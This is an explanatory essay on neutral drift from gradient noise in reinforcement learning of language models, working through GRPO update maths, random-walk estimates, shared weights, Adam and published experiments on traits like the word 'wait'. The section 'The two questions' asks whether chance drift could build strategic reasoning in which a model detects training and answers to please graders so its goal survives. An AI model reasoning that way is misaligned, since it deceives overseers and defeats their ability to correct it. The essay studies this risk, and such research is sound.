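# Neutral drift from gradient noise in long reinforcement learning runs

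## The question and the background it needs

In reinforcement learning, neutral drift is undirected change in a habit that doesn't affect a model's reward. It arises because training uses a finite sample of the model's attempts. A language model assigns probabilities to possible outputs given a prompt, and in this role researchers call it a policy. During training, the policy attempts a task many times, and a scoring rule grades each attempt, or rollout. An update then raises the probability of whatever the better rollouts contained, including habits that were there by chance and didn't help. The name comes from population geneticists, who have studied the corresponding process in genes for about a century.

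A reasoning model writes out its working (the reasoning trace) before its final answer. If it sometimes writes "wait" in the trace, and the word has no bearing on whether the answer is right, then a reward for right answers gives no reason for the word to become more or less common. Yet its frequency changes a good deal in real runs. Kou, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited, Not Invented*, tracked the word through the training of open models. In one released run of OLMo-3, a model with seven billion parameters, it rose from 4.9 to 17.0 occurrences per 1,000 tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) by step 1,900, then fell to 12.4. They also trained the same starting model with their own recipe. After 400 steps, the word's frequency was 0.81 times its initial value in their run and 1.58 times in the released run. The difference could be due to luck, or one recipe could have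 favoured the word, and a single run of each is not enough to tell which.

### How one update works

The usual method is a policy-gradient update. The policy produces several rollouts for a prompt, and each receives a reward, say 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Subtracting a baseline from the reward gives the rollout's advantage, which measures how much better or worse it did than expected. The update then adjusts the policy's weights to make rollouts with a positive advantage more probable and those with a negative advantage less probable.

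Williams (1992), in *Simple Statistical Gradient-Following Algorithms for Connectionist Reinforcement Learning*, gave this family of methods its general form and the name REINFORCE. In the notation of language models the formula is

Δw = α (r − b) · ∂ ln π(o | q) / ∂w

Here w is one weight in the network and Δw is the change to it. The learning rate α is a small positive number that scales the change. The reward is r, the baseline is b, and π(o | q) is the probability that the policy gave to the output o when the prompt was q. The last factor is a derivative that measures how strongly an increase in w would raise the log-probability of o. The formula has no term for which part of the output earned the reward.

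GRPO, short for group relative policy optimization, is a common algorithm that gets its baseline from the other attempts at the same prompt. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), the paper that introduced it, defines the advantage of rollout i as

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r)) / std(r)

where rᵢ is the reward of that rollout, and mean(r) and std(r) are the average and the standard deviation of the rewards in its group. Every token in the rollout receives the same Aᵢ, so the step that cracked the problem and a "wait" three lines earlier get equal credit. The original experiments used 64 rollouts per question. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes that GRPO often runs with far more samples per prompt than older methods, because a rollout's advantage depends entirely on how it compares with its peers.

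### A neutral word in four rollouts

To see what happens to "wait", it helps to measure its frequency as a logit, the log-odds of a probability: ln(p / (1 − p)). A logit of 0 means 50%, −4.6 means about 1%, and −13.8 means about one in a million. Logits are convenient because the update acts on them directly. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, use a toy policy in which every possible action has its own logit. For a habit that a rollout either shows or lacks, their GRPO rule becomes

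Δℓ = (η / G) · Σ Aᵢ (yᵢ − p)

Here ℓ is the logit, η is the learning rate, and G is the number of rollouts in the group. Each yᵢ is 1 if rollout i contains "wait" and 0 otherwise, p is the current probability of the word, and Σ sums over the group.

When G is 4, with two right answers and two wrong ones, the mean reward and the standard deviation are both 0.5, so the advantages are +1, +1, −1 and −1. These sum to zero, so the terms in p cancel. If exactly one rollout contains "wait", the push depends only on whether that rollout's answer is right.

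| Rollout with "wait" | Answer | Advantage | Push on the logit |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | right | +1 | +η/4 |
| Second | right | +1 | +η/4 |
| Third | wrong | −1 | −η/4 |
| Fourth | wrong | −1 | −η/4 |

Since the word has nothing to do with correctness, all four cases are equally likely and the average push is zero. But every individual push in the last column is nonzero. The variance of the push, meaning its average squared distance from the mean, is η²/16.

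The symmetry is specific to this example. With three right answers and one wrong, the advantages are +0.58 for each right answer and −1.73 for the wrong one. The word then gains in three cases out of four and loses three times as much in the fourth, so the average change is again zero. *A stochastic version of the Price equation* describes the same balance in biology. Under pure drift, a higher chance of moving one way goes with a larger step the other way.

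Some groups give a word no push. When all four answers are right, every advantage is zero. A word that appears in none of the rollouts, or in all of them, also gets no push in this toy setting. If two rollouts contain "wait" and one is right and the other wrong, their pushes cancel exactly. But a training batch holds many groups, and their pushes rarely sum to zero. Suppose half the rollouts in a batch of 1,024 are right, and "wait" is placed at random in a quarter of them all. The right and wrong rollouts will contain the word equally often in only about 6 batches out of 100. In the rest, the word gets a push even though it had no effect on whether the answers were right.

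### What counts as neutral

A trait is any property that a grader can score in a rollout, such as a phrase like "Wait", a formatting habit, or a kind of reasoning. The trait level is the average score over the policy's outputs, which for a yes-or-no trait is its frequency.

A trait's selective advantage, written g, is the average reward of rollouts that have it minus the average reward of rollouts that lack it, divided by the standard deviation of reward within a group. This scaling suits GRPO, which also divides by that standard deviation. If half of all rollouts succeed, the standard deviation is 0.5, and a trait whose rollouts succeed one percentage point more often has a g of 0.02. Geneticists use a similar number, the selection coefficient, which *Quantifying evolutionary dynamics from variant-frequency time series* defines as the relative difference in fitness between two variants.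 In the toy rule above, with large groups, the average push on the logit is η p(1 − p) g.

A trait is neutral if its g is zero. Selection is change in a trait caused by a nonzero g. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Genetic Drift* explains the difference between selection and drift with an urn of coloured balls. Picking out the red balls is selection, because the sampling depends on colour. Drift is like drawing blindfolded: colour doesn't affect which balls are taken, but the proportions in the handful still differ from those in the urn, more so when the handful is small. In the entry's account, drift and selection are different processes that can lead to the same outcome, so a rise in "wait" does not by itself show which one caused it.

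For "wait" to be neutral, it must neither improve the answer nor tend to appear alongside something that does. A trait that has no effect on the answer can still appear more often in good rollouts because it occurs together with something useful, and its g is then positive. Soubki and colleagues call this hitchhiking and track it with the Price equation, a formula from evolutionary biology.

Evidence on whether "wait" affects correctness is mixed. Wang, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *Wait, We Don't Need to "Wait"! Removing Thinking Tokens Improves Reasoning Efficiency*, blocked three models from writing "wait", "hmm" and similar words. On three sets of competition mathematics, accuracy changed by between −2.67 and +6.00 points, while outputs became 13 to 31% shorter. That fits "wait" having little effect on correctness in mathematics, but on visual problems, blocking the words lowered the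 accuracy of two other models on every test. Correlational evidence also fits a small effect less well. Hwang, Heo and colleagues (2026), in *Oops, Wait*, measured the probability of "Wait" at the start of a new paragraph in a 32-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1. It averaged 25.75% in traces that ended in a wrong answer and 15.40% in those that ended in a right one.

This gap probably overstates the selective advantage that matters in training. Hwang and colleagues pooled traces over different problems, and a hard problem plausibly produces both more errors and more second thoughts. GRPO only compares rollouts for the same prompt, so differences in difficulty between prompts don't affect the comparison. Still, some selection on the word seems likely in some recipes. Kou and colleagues fine-tuned a small model until it wrote "wait" 7.52 times per 1,000 tokens. After 400 steps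 of their GRPO recipe, the word did not appear once in three million tokens. Variants with fewer fine-tuning examples and with a longer output limit lost it almost as completely. Repeated losses in one direction point to a directed cause. The perfectly neutral "wait" is an idealisation, useful for showing what chance alone does.

### The average over runs and the single run

A single run can drift even though the pushes cancel in expectation, because an expectation is an average over many possible runs. This matters because a developer trains one run and ships the result. Suppose that each update moves the logit up or down by η/4 with equal probability, as in the table. The logit then follows a random walk, a path made of successive random steps. Its average position over all possible runs stays at the starting point, but after 100 updates only about 8 runs in 100 would be there. The runs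 spread apart because the variances of independent steps add up.

Williams's main theorem, published in 1992, concerns the average update, which points in a direction that increases expected reward. He also discussed a simple version of the algorithm with two possible actions, which always settles permanently on one of them. Although the expected movement is towards the better action at every step, there is always some chance that a run settles on the worse one. He compared this to a biased random walk between two barriers, which can end at the wrong barrier. Since chance can override a preference for the better action, it can more easily determine a trait for which there is no preference.

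Language model runs have diverged in this way in experiments, but so far only in traits that are not known to be neutral. Soubki and colleagues trained a small model on arithmetic questions that came with a suggested answer, and rewarded only correctness. When the suggestion was right 75% of the time, two of three runs ended up following almost every wrong suggestion, and the third did not. The runs differed only in their seed, the number used to generate a run's random choices. *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training* (Sullivan and Koller, 2026) likewise reports that runs from the same model and data developed distinct ways of writing.

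Sullivan and Koller's title uses "drift" in another sense, to mean the distance between a model's language and human language, whatever caused it. In physics, engineering and the mathematics of random processes, drift is the predictable part of the motion, which remains after averaging. Genetic drift is the opposite, the random part, as *Scaling approaches and macroecology provide a foundation for assessing ecological resilience* points out. *From biophysics to evolutionary genetics* calls the geneticists' term "an unfortunate name which may falsely suggest a deterministic effect". The term "neutral drift" still follows the geneticists' usage, and a safer name for the predictable part is "directed push".

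### The two questions

We first need to judge how far neutral traits can move over a run of thousands of updates. Short experiments provide little evidence about this. Soubki and colleagues tracked five of a model's internal features that initially had almost no correlation with reward. These features stayed close to their starting levels overall, but the training lasted only 20 updates.

The second is whether this kind of movement could produce strategic reasoning, meaning organised reasoning about the model's own training or oversight in the service of a goal. For example, a trace might show the model working out that it is in training, inferring what the graders want, and giving that answer so that training leaves its goal intact. "Wait" is a surface habit that can spread through a shift in the probability of one word. Strategic reasoning has several parts that must fit together, and in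 a model that almost never produces it, its logit may start near −13.8 or lower.

This question matters to people who worry about deceptive models because such a model could score well in training for its own reasons, so its good behaviour in tests would be poor evidence of how it would behave elsewhere. Much of the debate over whether training would produce such a model is about whether deception would earn more reward. Neutral drift needs no such incentive, so if it could build strategic reasoning, training could still produce a deceptive model even after a developer had removed every reward for deception.

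Chance can also affect a good deal of the text in a reasoning trace. Sullivan and Koller stress that a reward for the final answer alone puts no direct pressure on how the trace reads. *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* reports experiments with the Qwen2.5 models in which such training raised accuracy without reliably making the written reasoning matter to the answer.

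But making a trait more common is different from creating it. Kou and colleagues examined 18 runs that applied reinforcement learning directly to base models that did not already write "wait". Accuracy rose by a median of 42.9 points, but in 17 of the 18 runs the word stayed below 0.05 occurrences per 1,000 tokens. Where the word was common, it had nearly always come from earlier training data. Similarly, a model might learn strategic reasoning from human text, and random pushes might then make that reasoning more frequent without having created any of the ability.

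## Calculating how far a neutral trait wanders

How far a neutral trait drifts by chance in one run depends on the learning rate, the number of rollouts per step, the number of steps, and how common the trait already is. The calculation takes only a few lines for a simplified policy, but real networks violate several of its assumptions, so the results illustrate drift rather than forecast it for any particular model.

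### The size of one step

Consider a trait that each rollout either shows or lacks, with frequency p and logit ℓ. If a step uses N rollouts in total, the toy rule for a single group extends to

Δℓ = (η / N) · Σ Aᵢ (yᵢ − p)

where yᵢ is again 1 if rollout i shows the trait and 0 if it doesn't. The calculation assumes that:

- the trait has its own logit, and nothing else in training moves it;
- every rollout shows the trait with the same probability p, independently of the others;
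- the advantages have mean 0 and variance 1 and are independent of the trait, which makes it neutral;
- the update is a plain gradient step, without a KL penalty (a charge for moving away from a reference model) and without an optimiser such as Adam, which rescales the steps.

Under these assumptions the average step is zero. The average of Aᵢ(yᵢ − p) equals the average of Aᵢ times the average of yᵢ − p, and both of those are zero. Its variance is the average of Aᵢ² times the average of (yᵢ − p)², which comes to 1 × p(1 − p). The advantages within a group do depend on one another, since they must sum to zero. But the yᵢ don't, so the cross terms average to zero and the N variances simply add. Multiplying the total by (η/N)² gives

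Var(Δℓ) = η² p(1 − p) / N

For a single group of four rollouts and a word that appears in a quarter of rollouts on average, this is about 0.047η². The earlier example with "wait" gave η²/16, or about 0.063η². The general figure is lower mainly because it includes groups in which the word never appears and so gets no push.

### The spread after thousands of steps

Steps at different times are uncorrelated, so their variances add too. As long as p stays near its starting value, the spread of the logit after T steps is about

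spread ≈ η · √(T p(1 − p) / N)

Here "spread" means the trait's standard deviation across many runs that differ only by chance. The spread grows with the square root of the run length T, so a run must be four times as long for the spread to double. Using four times as many rollouts per step halves the spread.

Suppose η = 0.1 and a trait starts at 50% and drifts for 10,000 steps. With N = 1,024, the spread is 0.1 × √(10,000 × 0.25 / 1,024), or about 0.16 logits. About two-thirds of runs would end within one standard deviation of the start, with the trait between 46% and 54%. With N = 16, the spread is 1.25 logits and the corresponding range is 22% to 78%. The 1.25 figure is a few per cent too large, because the formula holds p(1 − p) at 0.25 while the real value falls as the trait moves away from 50%.

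The η in this example is a step size for the logit, not the learning rate that a developer sets for a network's weights, which is usually far smaller. One way to judge whether 0.1 is reasonable is to check how fast the policy would learn something useful at that rate. *Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) solves the same kind of one-logit model for the success rate on a single prompt. With a perfect grader and η = 0.1, the success rate in that solution rises from 50% to 90% in about 53 updates. So 10,000 steps at this rate is a lot of training, and the example's assumptions favor large drift.

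The estimate also overstates the spread because groups in which all the answers are right, or all are wrong, contribute no noise. If only half the groups in each batch contain both right and wrong answers, the spread falls by a factor of √2.

### Why narrow traits have a small N

N counts only the rollouts that could show the trait. Any rollout can contain "wait", so N is 1,024 for that word in a batch of 1,024 rollouts, which gives good and bad luck 1,024 chances to cancel. A habit of labelling triangles in a certain way can appear only on geometry problems. If each batch has one geometry prompt with 16 rollouts, N is 16 for that habit, whatever the batch size. If geometry prompts appear only in every tenth batch, T is smaller too.

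Whether the narrow habit wanders further depends on how the training code averages. The figure of 1.25 logits assumes that η multiplies the average over the 16 relevant rollouts. If the code divides by all 1,024 instead, the habit receives 1/64 of that step, and its spread after 10,000 steps is only about 0.02 logits. Adam can undo much of this dilution. Dilution shrinks the noise and any average push from the reward equally, so a narrow trait's updates are noisier relative to that push in either case.

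### When selection overtakes noise

Now suppose the trait is slightly useful, with a selective advantage g of 0.01. If half of all rollouts succeed, rollouts with the trait succeed half a percentage point more often. The average push per step, η p(1 − p) g, is then 0.00025 logits in the example. The random part of a step is about 6 times as large as this push when N is 1,024 and 50 times as large when N is 16, so the selection can't be seen in a single step.

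But the directed pushes all point the same way. Over 10,000 steps they add up to 2.5 logits, if p(1 − p) stays at its starting value. That would take the trait from 50% to 92%. In fact the push weakens as the trait spreads. Allowing for this, the logit satisfies

ℓ + sinh ℓ = η g T / 2

for a trait that starts at 50%. The solution is about 1.9 logits, or a frequency of 87%.

The total directed push grows in proportion to T, and the spread only with √T. Setting the two equal gives the step at which selection overtakes noise:

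T = 1 / (g² N p(1 − p))

For g = 0.01 and p = 0.5, the crossover comes at 39 steps with N = 1,024 and at 2,500 steps with N = 16. The learning rate cancels, so the crossover stays at the same step even when dilution makes both effects smaller.

At the crossover, a single run is still weak evidence of the direction of selection, since about one run in six would have moved against it. By 10,000 steps with N = 16, the uncorrected directed push is twice the spread, and about one run in 40 would have moved the wrong way. With N = 1,024, the push is 16 times the spread, and a run is practically certain to move in the direction of selection.

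The same formula shows how weak selection must be for a trait to behave as though it were neutral.

| Trait that starts at 50%, η = 0.1 | N = 1,024 | N = 16 |
|---|---|---|
| Spread after 10,000 steps | 0.16 logits | 1.25 logits |
| Frequency one standard deviation either side | 46% or 54% | 22% or 78% |
| Step at which g = 0.01 overtakes noise | 39 | 2,500 |
| g that equals the noise after 10,000 steps | 0.0006 | 0.005 |

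The last row, for a widespread habit in a large batch, is the most useful for judging a real trait. There, a g of 0.0006 shifts the habit as much over 10,000 steps as chance does. If half of rollouts succeed, that g is a difference of 0.03 percentage points in success rate. A habit like "wait" could easily affect correctness by that much, or occur alongside something that does. Large batches and long runs therefore make selection the more likely explanation for a big change in a common habit, even when the habit looks useless.

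A simulation by Soubki and colleagues shows the directed part on its own. They trained a policy on 512 prompts with 16 possible answers each, rewarded only the quality of the answer, and varied how strongly an unrewarded trait correlated with quality. The trait rose when the correlation was positive and fell when it was negative. They averaged their curves over five seeds, which shrinks the random part by a factor of √5 and leaves the directed part intact, so the curves are of little use for estimating how far a single run wanders.

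### Near 0% and 100%

The factor p(1 − p) slows the walk when p is near 0 or 1. At a frequency of 1%, the spread in logits is a fifth of what it is at 50%. Over 10,000 steps, a trait that starts at 1% would typically end between 0.8% and 1.3% if N = 16, and would barely move if N = 1,024.

In terms of frequency the slowdown is stronger still. A small change in the logit changes the frequency by p(1 − p) times as much, so the typical change in frequency per step is

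η · [p(1 − p)]^(3/2) / √N

At 1% this is about 127 times smaller than at 50%, because few rollouts show a rare trait. It is also small for very common traits, because few rollouts lack them.

Under this rule, though, the walk never stops permanently, because a frequency of exactly 0% or 100% would need an infinite logit, which finite steps can't produce. Over a very long run, trajectories collect near the two ends because the frequency changes more slowly there than in the middle. They can still return, but that may take far longer than any training run.

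### Whether the logit or the frequency is unbiased

In this model the average change in the logit is zero, but the average change in the frequency isn't. Suppose a trait at 10% moves up or down by one logit with equal probability. It ends at 23% or 4%, and the average is 13.6%. The curve that turns logits into frequencies bends upwards below 50%, so equal steps up and down in the logit raise the average frequency. Above 50% the curve bends the other way, and the average frequency falls.

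Mathematicians call this second-order effect an Itô correction. Its size per step is about

½ · p(1 − p)(1 − 2p) · Var(Δℓ)

which is an average push of the frequency towards 50%. It is usually small. For a trait that starts at 10%, it adds about 2 percentage points over 10,000 steps with N = 16, and about 0.03 points with N = 1,024.

The bias goes the other way if the randomness acts directly on the frequency. Take a trait at 10% that moves to 5% or 15% with equal probability. The average frequency stays at 10%, but the average logit falls from −2.20 to −2.34. So a claim that a neutral trait "has no average push" must specify a scale, and the right scale depends on the parametrisation, meaning which numbers the training algorithm adjusts.

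For ordinary policy-gradient training, the logit is the natural choice. *The Dynamics of Policy Gradient in Social Dilemmas with Partner Selection* (Russell, Leung and Turrini, 2026) derives an equation for agents that learn by REINFORCE whether to cooperate in repeated games. Noise enters the equation through the logits, so the probability of cooperating, p, takes random steps proportional to p(1 − p) and gets an extra average push proportional to p(1 − p)(1 − 2p). Both factors match the calculation above, and the paper's simulations agree well with the equation. *The impact of uncertainty on regularized learning in games* (2025) derives the same kind of bias for a wider family of learning rules.

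Some algorithms use the natural gradient, which rescales each update according to how much it changes the policy's output probabilities. In the one-logit model this means dividing the step by p(1 − p). The average step in the logit is still zero, but the noise fades more slowly as p nears 0 or 1. Fabbricatore and Palyulin (2022), in *Gradient dynamics in reinforcement learning*, studied this case for a policy that chooses between two actions with random rewards, and found a push towards 50% proportional to η²(1 − 2p). They called it "mutations", because mutation in biology also keeps a population from becoming uniform. A large learning rate keeps their policy away from certainty, while a small one lets it settle on the better action.

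### The Wright–Fisher model

The Wright–Fisher model, the standard description of drift in genetics, adds the noise directly to the frequency. Each generation consists of M gene copies drawn at random from the previous one, so the frequency p of a neutral variant has an average change of zero and a variance of p(1 − p)/M per generation. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, smaller populations lose variants or become uniform sooner. A batch of rollouts resembles a generation, but it only shifts the policy, by an amount that depends on η, instead of replacing it. Matching the two variances at p = 0.5 and η = 0.1 shows that training with 16 rollouts per step drifts like a population of 25,600 gene copies, and training with 1,024 drifts like one of about 1.6 million. The equivalent population grows as p approaches 0 or 1, and at p = 0.01, 16 rollouts correspond to about 16 million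 copies. A Wright–Fisher population eventually reaches exactly 0% or 100% and, without mutation, stays there, whereas drift under the plain logit rule only slows down near those limits.

### Published equations for GRPO

Several groups have written equations for how GRPO shifts probability between kinds of answer. Many start from the replicator equation of evolutionary game theory, in which an option's share grows at a rate equal to its share times its fitness advantage over the average. The simplest versions are mean-field equations, which replace the random sample of rollouts with its average, as if every step used infinitely many rollouts.

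Rad and colleagues' main equation is of this type. The probability of a wrong answer changes in proportion to [p(1 − p)]² times the difference in average advantage between right and wrong answers. One factor of p(1 − p) comes from the gradient and the other from converting logits into frequencies, as in the calculation above. If the difference is zero, the equation predicts no change. For a neutral trait, this gives the right average logit but leaves out the random wandering. In their experiments on Python tasks with deliberately corrupted grading, accuracy rose when the grader was better than chance and fell when it was worse. These results support the directed part of the theory but don't test the size of the random part.

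The paper later adds a noise term, which it compares to genetic drift. The term is inversely proportional to the square root of the group size and vanishes when the trait's frequency p is 0% or 100%. However, the paper gives the frequency noise the Wright–Fisher form, proportional to √(p(1 − p)). With a plain gradient on the logits, the noise should gain another factor of p(1 − p) when converted to a change in frequency. Leaving out this factor makes the noise 4 times larger at 50% and about 100 times larger at 1%, so the paper's version would make a rare trait wander much more than the plain update does.

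The replicator model in *The Reasoning-Creativity Trade-off* (Ruiz Luyten and van der Schaar, 2026) keeps the batch noise. GRPO gives all correct solutions to a problem the same score, so their relative shares have no directed push, and sampling noise moves them at random until one or a few dominate. The authors prove that the noise matters in the limit of small steps only if the learning rate divided by the batch size doesn't go to zero. The random-walk formula implies the same, since halving η and doubling T leaves the total directed push unchanged but reduces the spread by a factor of √2.

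Their prediction that one solution takes over completely is less well supported. They add the noise directly to the frequencies, as in Wright–Fisher, so solutions can disappear in finite time unless something keeps their frequencies above a minimum. They also treat the noise as independent of the rewards, but in GRPO it reaches the policy through the advantages and stops when every rollout in a group is correct. In their toy simulations with 12 possible solutions, the simplified GRPO update gives each correct solution a fixed, equal score, so there is no sampling noise. The policy can wander only in the version that draws groups of 8 to 32 attempts.

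The equations also differ in what happens to equally good solutions on average. Ruiz Luyten and van der Schaar's equation preserves the ratio between them. In Rad and colleagues' equation, the solution that starts out most common wins, even though its reward is no higher. This difference again comes from the parametrisation. When each solution has its own logit, plain gradient training samples the common one more often and so reinforces it more often. The natural gradient corrects for this. *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies* (2026) draws the same distinction between the natural gradient, which gives the replicator equation, and the ordinary gradient, which gives a "warped" version that doesn't conserve the ratios between the best options. The one-logit calculation leaves this effect out because it gives the trait a logit that depends only on whether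 the trait is present. A trait tied to one particular solution could become more common without any advantage in reward, and the direction of the change would be predictable.

Huang, Xu and Li (2026), in *All Work and No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy*, include noise from both the sampling of rollouts and the choice of prompts in their equation for GRPO and two related algorithms. The choice of prompts matters when a trait helps on some prompts and hurts on others. The one-logit calculation ignores this noise, but it is easy to estimate. Suppose each batch has 64 prompts with 16 rollouts each, the trait is at 50%, and its g varies between prompts with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 0.2. The choice of prompts then adds about 16% to the variance of each step, and so about 8% to the spread.

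Huang and colleagues retain the noise but conclude that the directed push outweighs it and concentrates the policy on one strategy. They argue in part that two strategies have exactly equal fitness with probability zero, since equality would require a continuously varying quantity to take one exact value. That is plausible, but the difference could still be very small. For a trait at 50% with a g of 0.0001, which is not exactly neutral, selection would need about 390,000 steps to overtake the noise with N = 1,024, and 25 million with N = 16. Over a run of 10,000 steps, the trait's final frequency would depend mainly on chance.

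## How shared weights and the optimiser change the estimate

The one-logit formula treats a trait as if it had its own parameter. In a language model, the weights that set the probability of "wait" also help produce thousands of other tokens, so chance differences in which rollouts contained those tokens change the probability of "wait" too. Adam, the optimiser that most developers use, then rescales each weight's update before applying it. Shared weights and Adam's rescaling both change how far a trait drifts, and the change is large for rare traits.

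### Noise through shared weights

Let Σ be the noise covariance of the batch gradient, a matrix that holds the variance of the noise in each weight and the covariance between each pair of weights. Let u be the trait's gradient, which lists how much the trait's logit would change per unit change in each weight. For a plain gradient step with learning rate η on the weights, the variance of the trait's change is about

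Var(Δℓ) = η² uᵀ Σ u

The product uᵀΣu is the noise covariance projected onto the trait's gradient, so it includes only noise in directions that affect the trait. If the trait's logit is a single weight not shared with other traits, then u is 1, Σ is p(1 − p)/N, and the estimate reduces to the one-logit formula.

In a two-weight example of sharing, the logit of "wait" is w₁ + 0.5w₂, and the logit of a second neutral habit, writing bulleted lists, is w₂. "Wait" appears in 1% of rollouts and lists in 50%, independently of each other. Gradient noise from lists moves w₂, which moves the logit of "wait" by half as much. In units of η²/N, the variance of a step in the logit of "wait" is 0.016 from its own noise and 0.063 from the noise from lists. The one-logit formula gives 0.010 in total, so sharing makes the spread (standard deviation) 2.8 times as large.

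Sharing weights matters more for rarer traits. For a trait at one in a million, 10,000 steps with η = 0.1 and N = 1,024 give a spread of 0.0003 logits if the trait has its own weight and 0.08 if it shares w₂ with lists. With N = 16, the shared figure is 0.6 logits, enough to nearly double the frequency. The factor p(1 − p) almost stops rare traits from drifting in the one-logit model, but it does little to limit drift in a rare trait that shares weights with common ones. However, 0.6 logits is a small part of the 13.8 that separate one in a million from 50%. The coupling of 0.5 is also an assumption, and traits that appear in very different contexts may share much less.

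Shared weights also carry directed pushes. If lists had a selective advantage of 0.01, they would rise from 50% to 87% over the same 10,000 steps, a gain of 1.9 logits. "Wait" would gain about half as many logits and rise from 1% to 2.5%, even though rollouts that contain it score no better than others. With N = 1,024, this gain is about 11 times the random spread of "Wait". So in a network, a g of zero no longer guarantees an average push of zero, and a useless habit that rises steadily may be a side effect of learning something else.

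### Distance in weights and change in behaviour

*SocialRL* (2026) measures total gradient noise by the trace of Σ, which is the sum of the noise variances over all weights. After T steps of pure noise, the expected squared distance of the weights from their start is η²T times the trace, while the variance of a trait is η²T times uᵀΣu. Both the distance and the trait's spread grow with √T, but the distance includes movement in every direction, while the trait responds to only one. If the noise is equally strong in d directions, the distance is √d times the typical movement along any direction chosen in advance. For a model with four billion weights and equal noise in every direction, √d is about 63,000.

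*To Critic Or Not To Critic* (2026) defines the noise scale as the gradient's variance relative to the squared length of its mean. The noise scale helps in choosing a batch size for the whole network, but the balance between noise and the average gradient's push on a single trait can be very different.

A model's behaviour can stay steady while its internals change a lot. Wilam (2026), in *Representational drift in a code model*, followed a 1.5-billion-parameter model through pretraining and recorded the 5% of neurons that responded most to each of 169 pieces of Python grammar. Only 14% of the neurons in these sets at an early checkpoint were still in them at the end of training. Over the same period, the model's loss at positions where grammar decides the next token stayed flat in 20 of 24 measured series. This was one pretraining run, with no reinforcement learning, and some of the turnover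 may have come from new learning.

### Evolution strategies compared with GRPO

The clearest measurement of a random walk in a language model's weights comes from evolution strategies, a training method that doesn't use gradients. At each step, the method makes several copies of the model, adds random noise to all the weights of each copy, scores the copies on the task, and moves the model's weights towards those of the copies that scored well. Hoy, Wang and Pan (2026), in *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry*, compared this method with GRPO on Qwen3-4B-Instruct, using four tasks with 200 training prompts each: Countdown (an arithmetic puzzle), mathematics, chemistry, and BoolQ (yes-or-no reading questions). Evolution strategies used 30 noisy copies per step. GRPO used Adam with weight decay, eight rollouts per prompt and no KL penalty.

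Trained on one task at a time, the two methods reached similar accuracy.

| Task | Before training | GRPO | Evolution strategies, 100 steps | Evolution strategies, 300 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Countdown | 20.5% | 74.5% | 75.1% | 78.6% |
| Mathematics | 61.8% | 68.8% | 72.4% | 74.0% |
| Chemistry | 63.4% | 74.9% | 68.1% | 76.5% |
| BoolQ | 83.7% | 86.6% | 87.2% | 88.1% |

The match is rough. When Hoy and colleagues trained on the tasks in sequence with three seeds, GRPO's chemistry accuracy after the chemistry stage averaged only 64.5%, with a standard deviation of 7.3 points.

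In the task sequence, 100 steps of evolution strategies per task moved the weights about 90 times as far from the start as GRPO did. Hoy and colleagues explain this as a random walk. Most directions in weight space barely affect the reward, so the scores give no guidance there and the injected noise accumulates. In d such directions, the expected squared distance after T steps is α²Td/N, where α is the step size (0.00075) and N is the number of noisy copies. With d set to four billion, the formula fits the measured distances almost exactly.

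| After training on | Random-walk formula | Evolution strategies | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Countdown | 87 | 87.28 | 1.00 |
| Mathematics | 122 | 122.76 | 1.15 |
| Chemistry | 150 | 149.99 | 1.65 |
| BoolQ | 173 | 173.00 | 1.84 |

In their theory, at most about eight parts in a billion of each step's squared length lie along the reward gradient. The model still learns because that small part keeps pointing the same way, while the effects of the rest on the task mostly cancel. The final updates from the two methods were nearly at right angles, yet models on the line between them lost no substantial accuracy.

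A long enough random walk does affect behaviour. Accuracy on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell from 77.5% to 73.8% under evolution strategies and rose to 78.3% under GRPO, although a test of instruction-following showed the opposite pattern. Training for 300 steps per task also damaged performance on earlier tasks. The projection formula misses this because it assumes that behaviour changes linearly with the weights. Curvature effects add up over all directions and grow with T instead of √T, so they can matter even when no single direction has moved far.

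GRPO's neutral traits could drift even though its weights move only a short distance. A distance of 1.00 was enough to raise Countdown accuracy by 54 points. Evolution strategies add noise to every weight, whether or not it affects the output. GRPO's noise comes from the gradients of text that the model sampled, so under plain gradient steps there is no noise in directions that change no output. But a neutral trait lies in a direction that changes the output without changing the reward, and GRPO does have noise in those directions. Hoy and colleagues' theory treats GRPO as noiseless, so it can't be used to estimate how much.

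Their results across seeds show that a single GRPO run can be unrepresentative. They used KL divergence to measure how much each training stage changed the model's output probabilities on the other tasks. Chemistry training shifted the BoolQ outputs by a median of 0.038 nats over three seeds, but by 4.431 nats in the seed with the largest shift, which could reflect an unstable run rather than ordinary drift.

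Other work suggests that directed movement makes up much of the path that reinforcement learning takes through the weights. *Linear Dynamics in the RLVR Training of Large Language Models* (2026) fitted a straight line to each weight's path over training and found that R² (the share of variation the line explains) was concentrated near 0.8. A random walk with no push averages roughly 0.4, so 0.8 is evidence of direction, though weaker than it looks. The path also bends, and in *You Only Need Minimal RLVR Training* (2026), the cosine similarity between the true direction and a forecast of the weights from the first 75 steps fell from 0.72 to 0.35 by step 500. Neither result rules out drift in a particular trait, because little of the overall movement may lie along the direction that affects that trait.

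### What Adam does to the noise

For every weight, Adam keeps a running average m of recent gradients and a running average v of recent squared gradients. Leaving out small corrections, its update is

Δw = η m / √v

When a weight's gradient is pure noise, √v settles near the noise's standard deviation, so dividing by √v cancels the size of the noise. All noise-dominated weights then wander at about the same rate, including those whose gradients are so small that plain gradient descent would hardly move them.

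With Adam at a fixed learning rate, quadrupling the number of rollouts halves the noise in the gradient but also halves √v, so the random walk no longer shrinks and the directed push doubles instead. Selection still overtakes noise after a number of steps proportional to 1/N.

Developers often raise the learning rate along with the batch size. *When Do Larger Batches Help Scale LLM Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) found that when the learning rate grew with the square root of the batch size, GRPO runs with 64 to 1,024 prompts per batch followed roughly the same learning curve for a given number of samples. Noise-dominated updates under Adam would produce this result, because quadrupling the batch and doubling η quadruples both the push and the noise variance per step, leaving each unchanged per rollout. The largest batches did not follow the pattern, which suggests that noise no longer dominated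 there.

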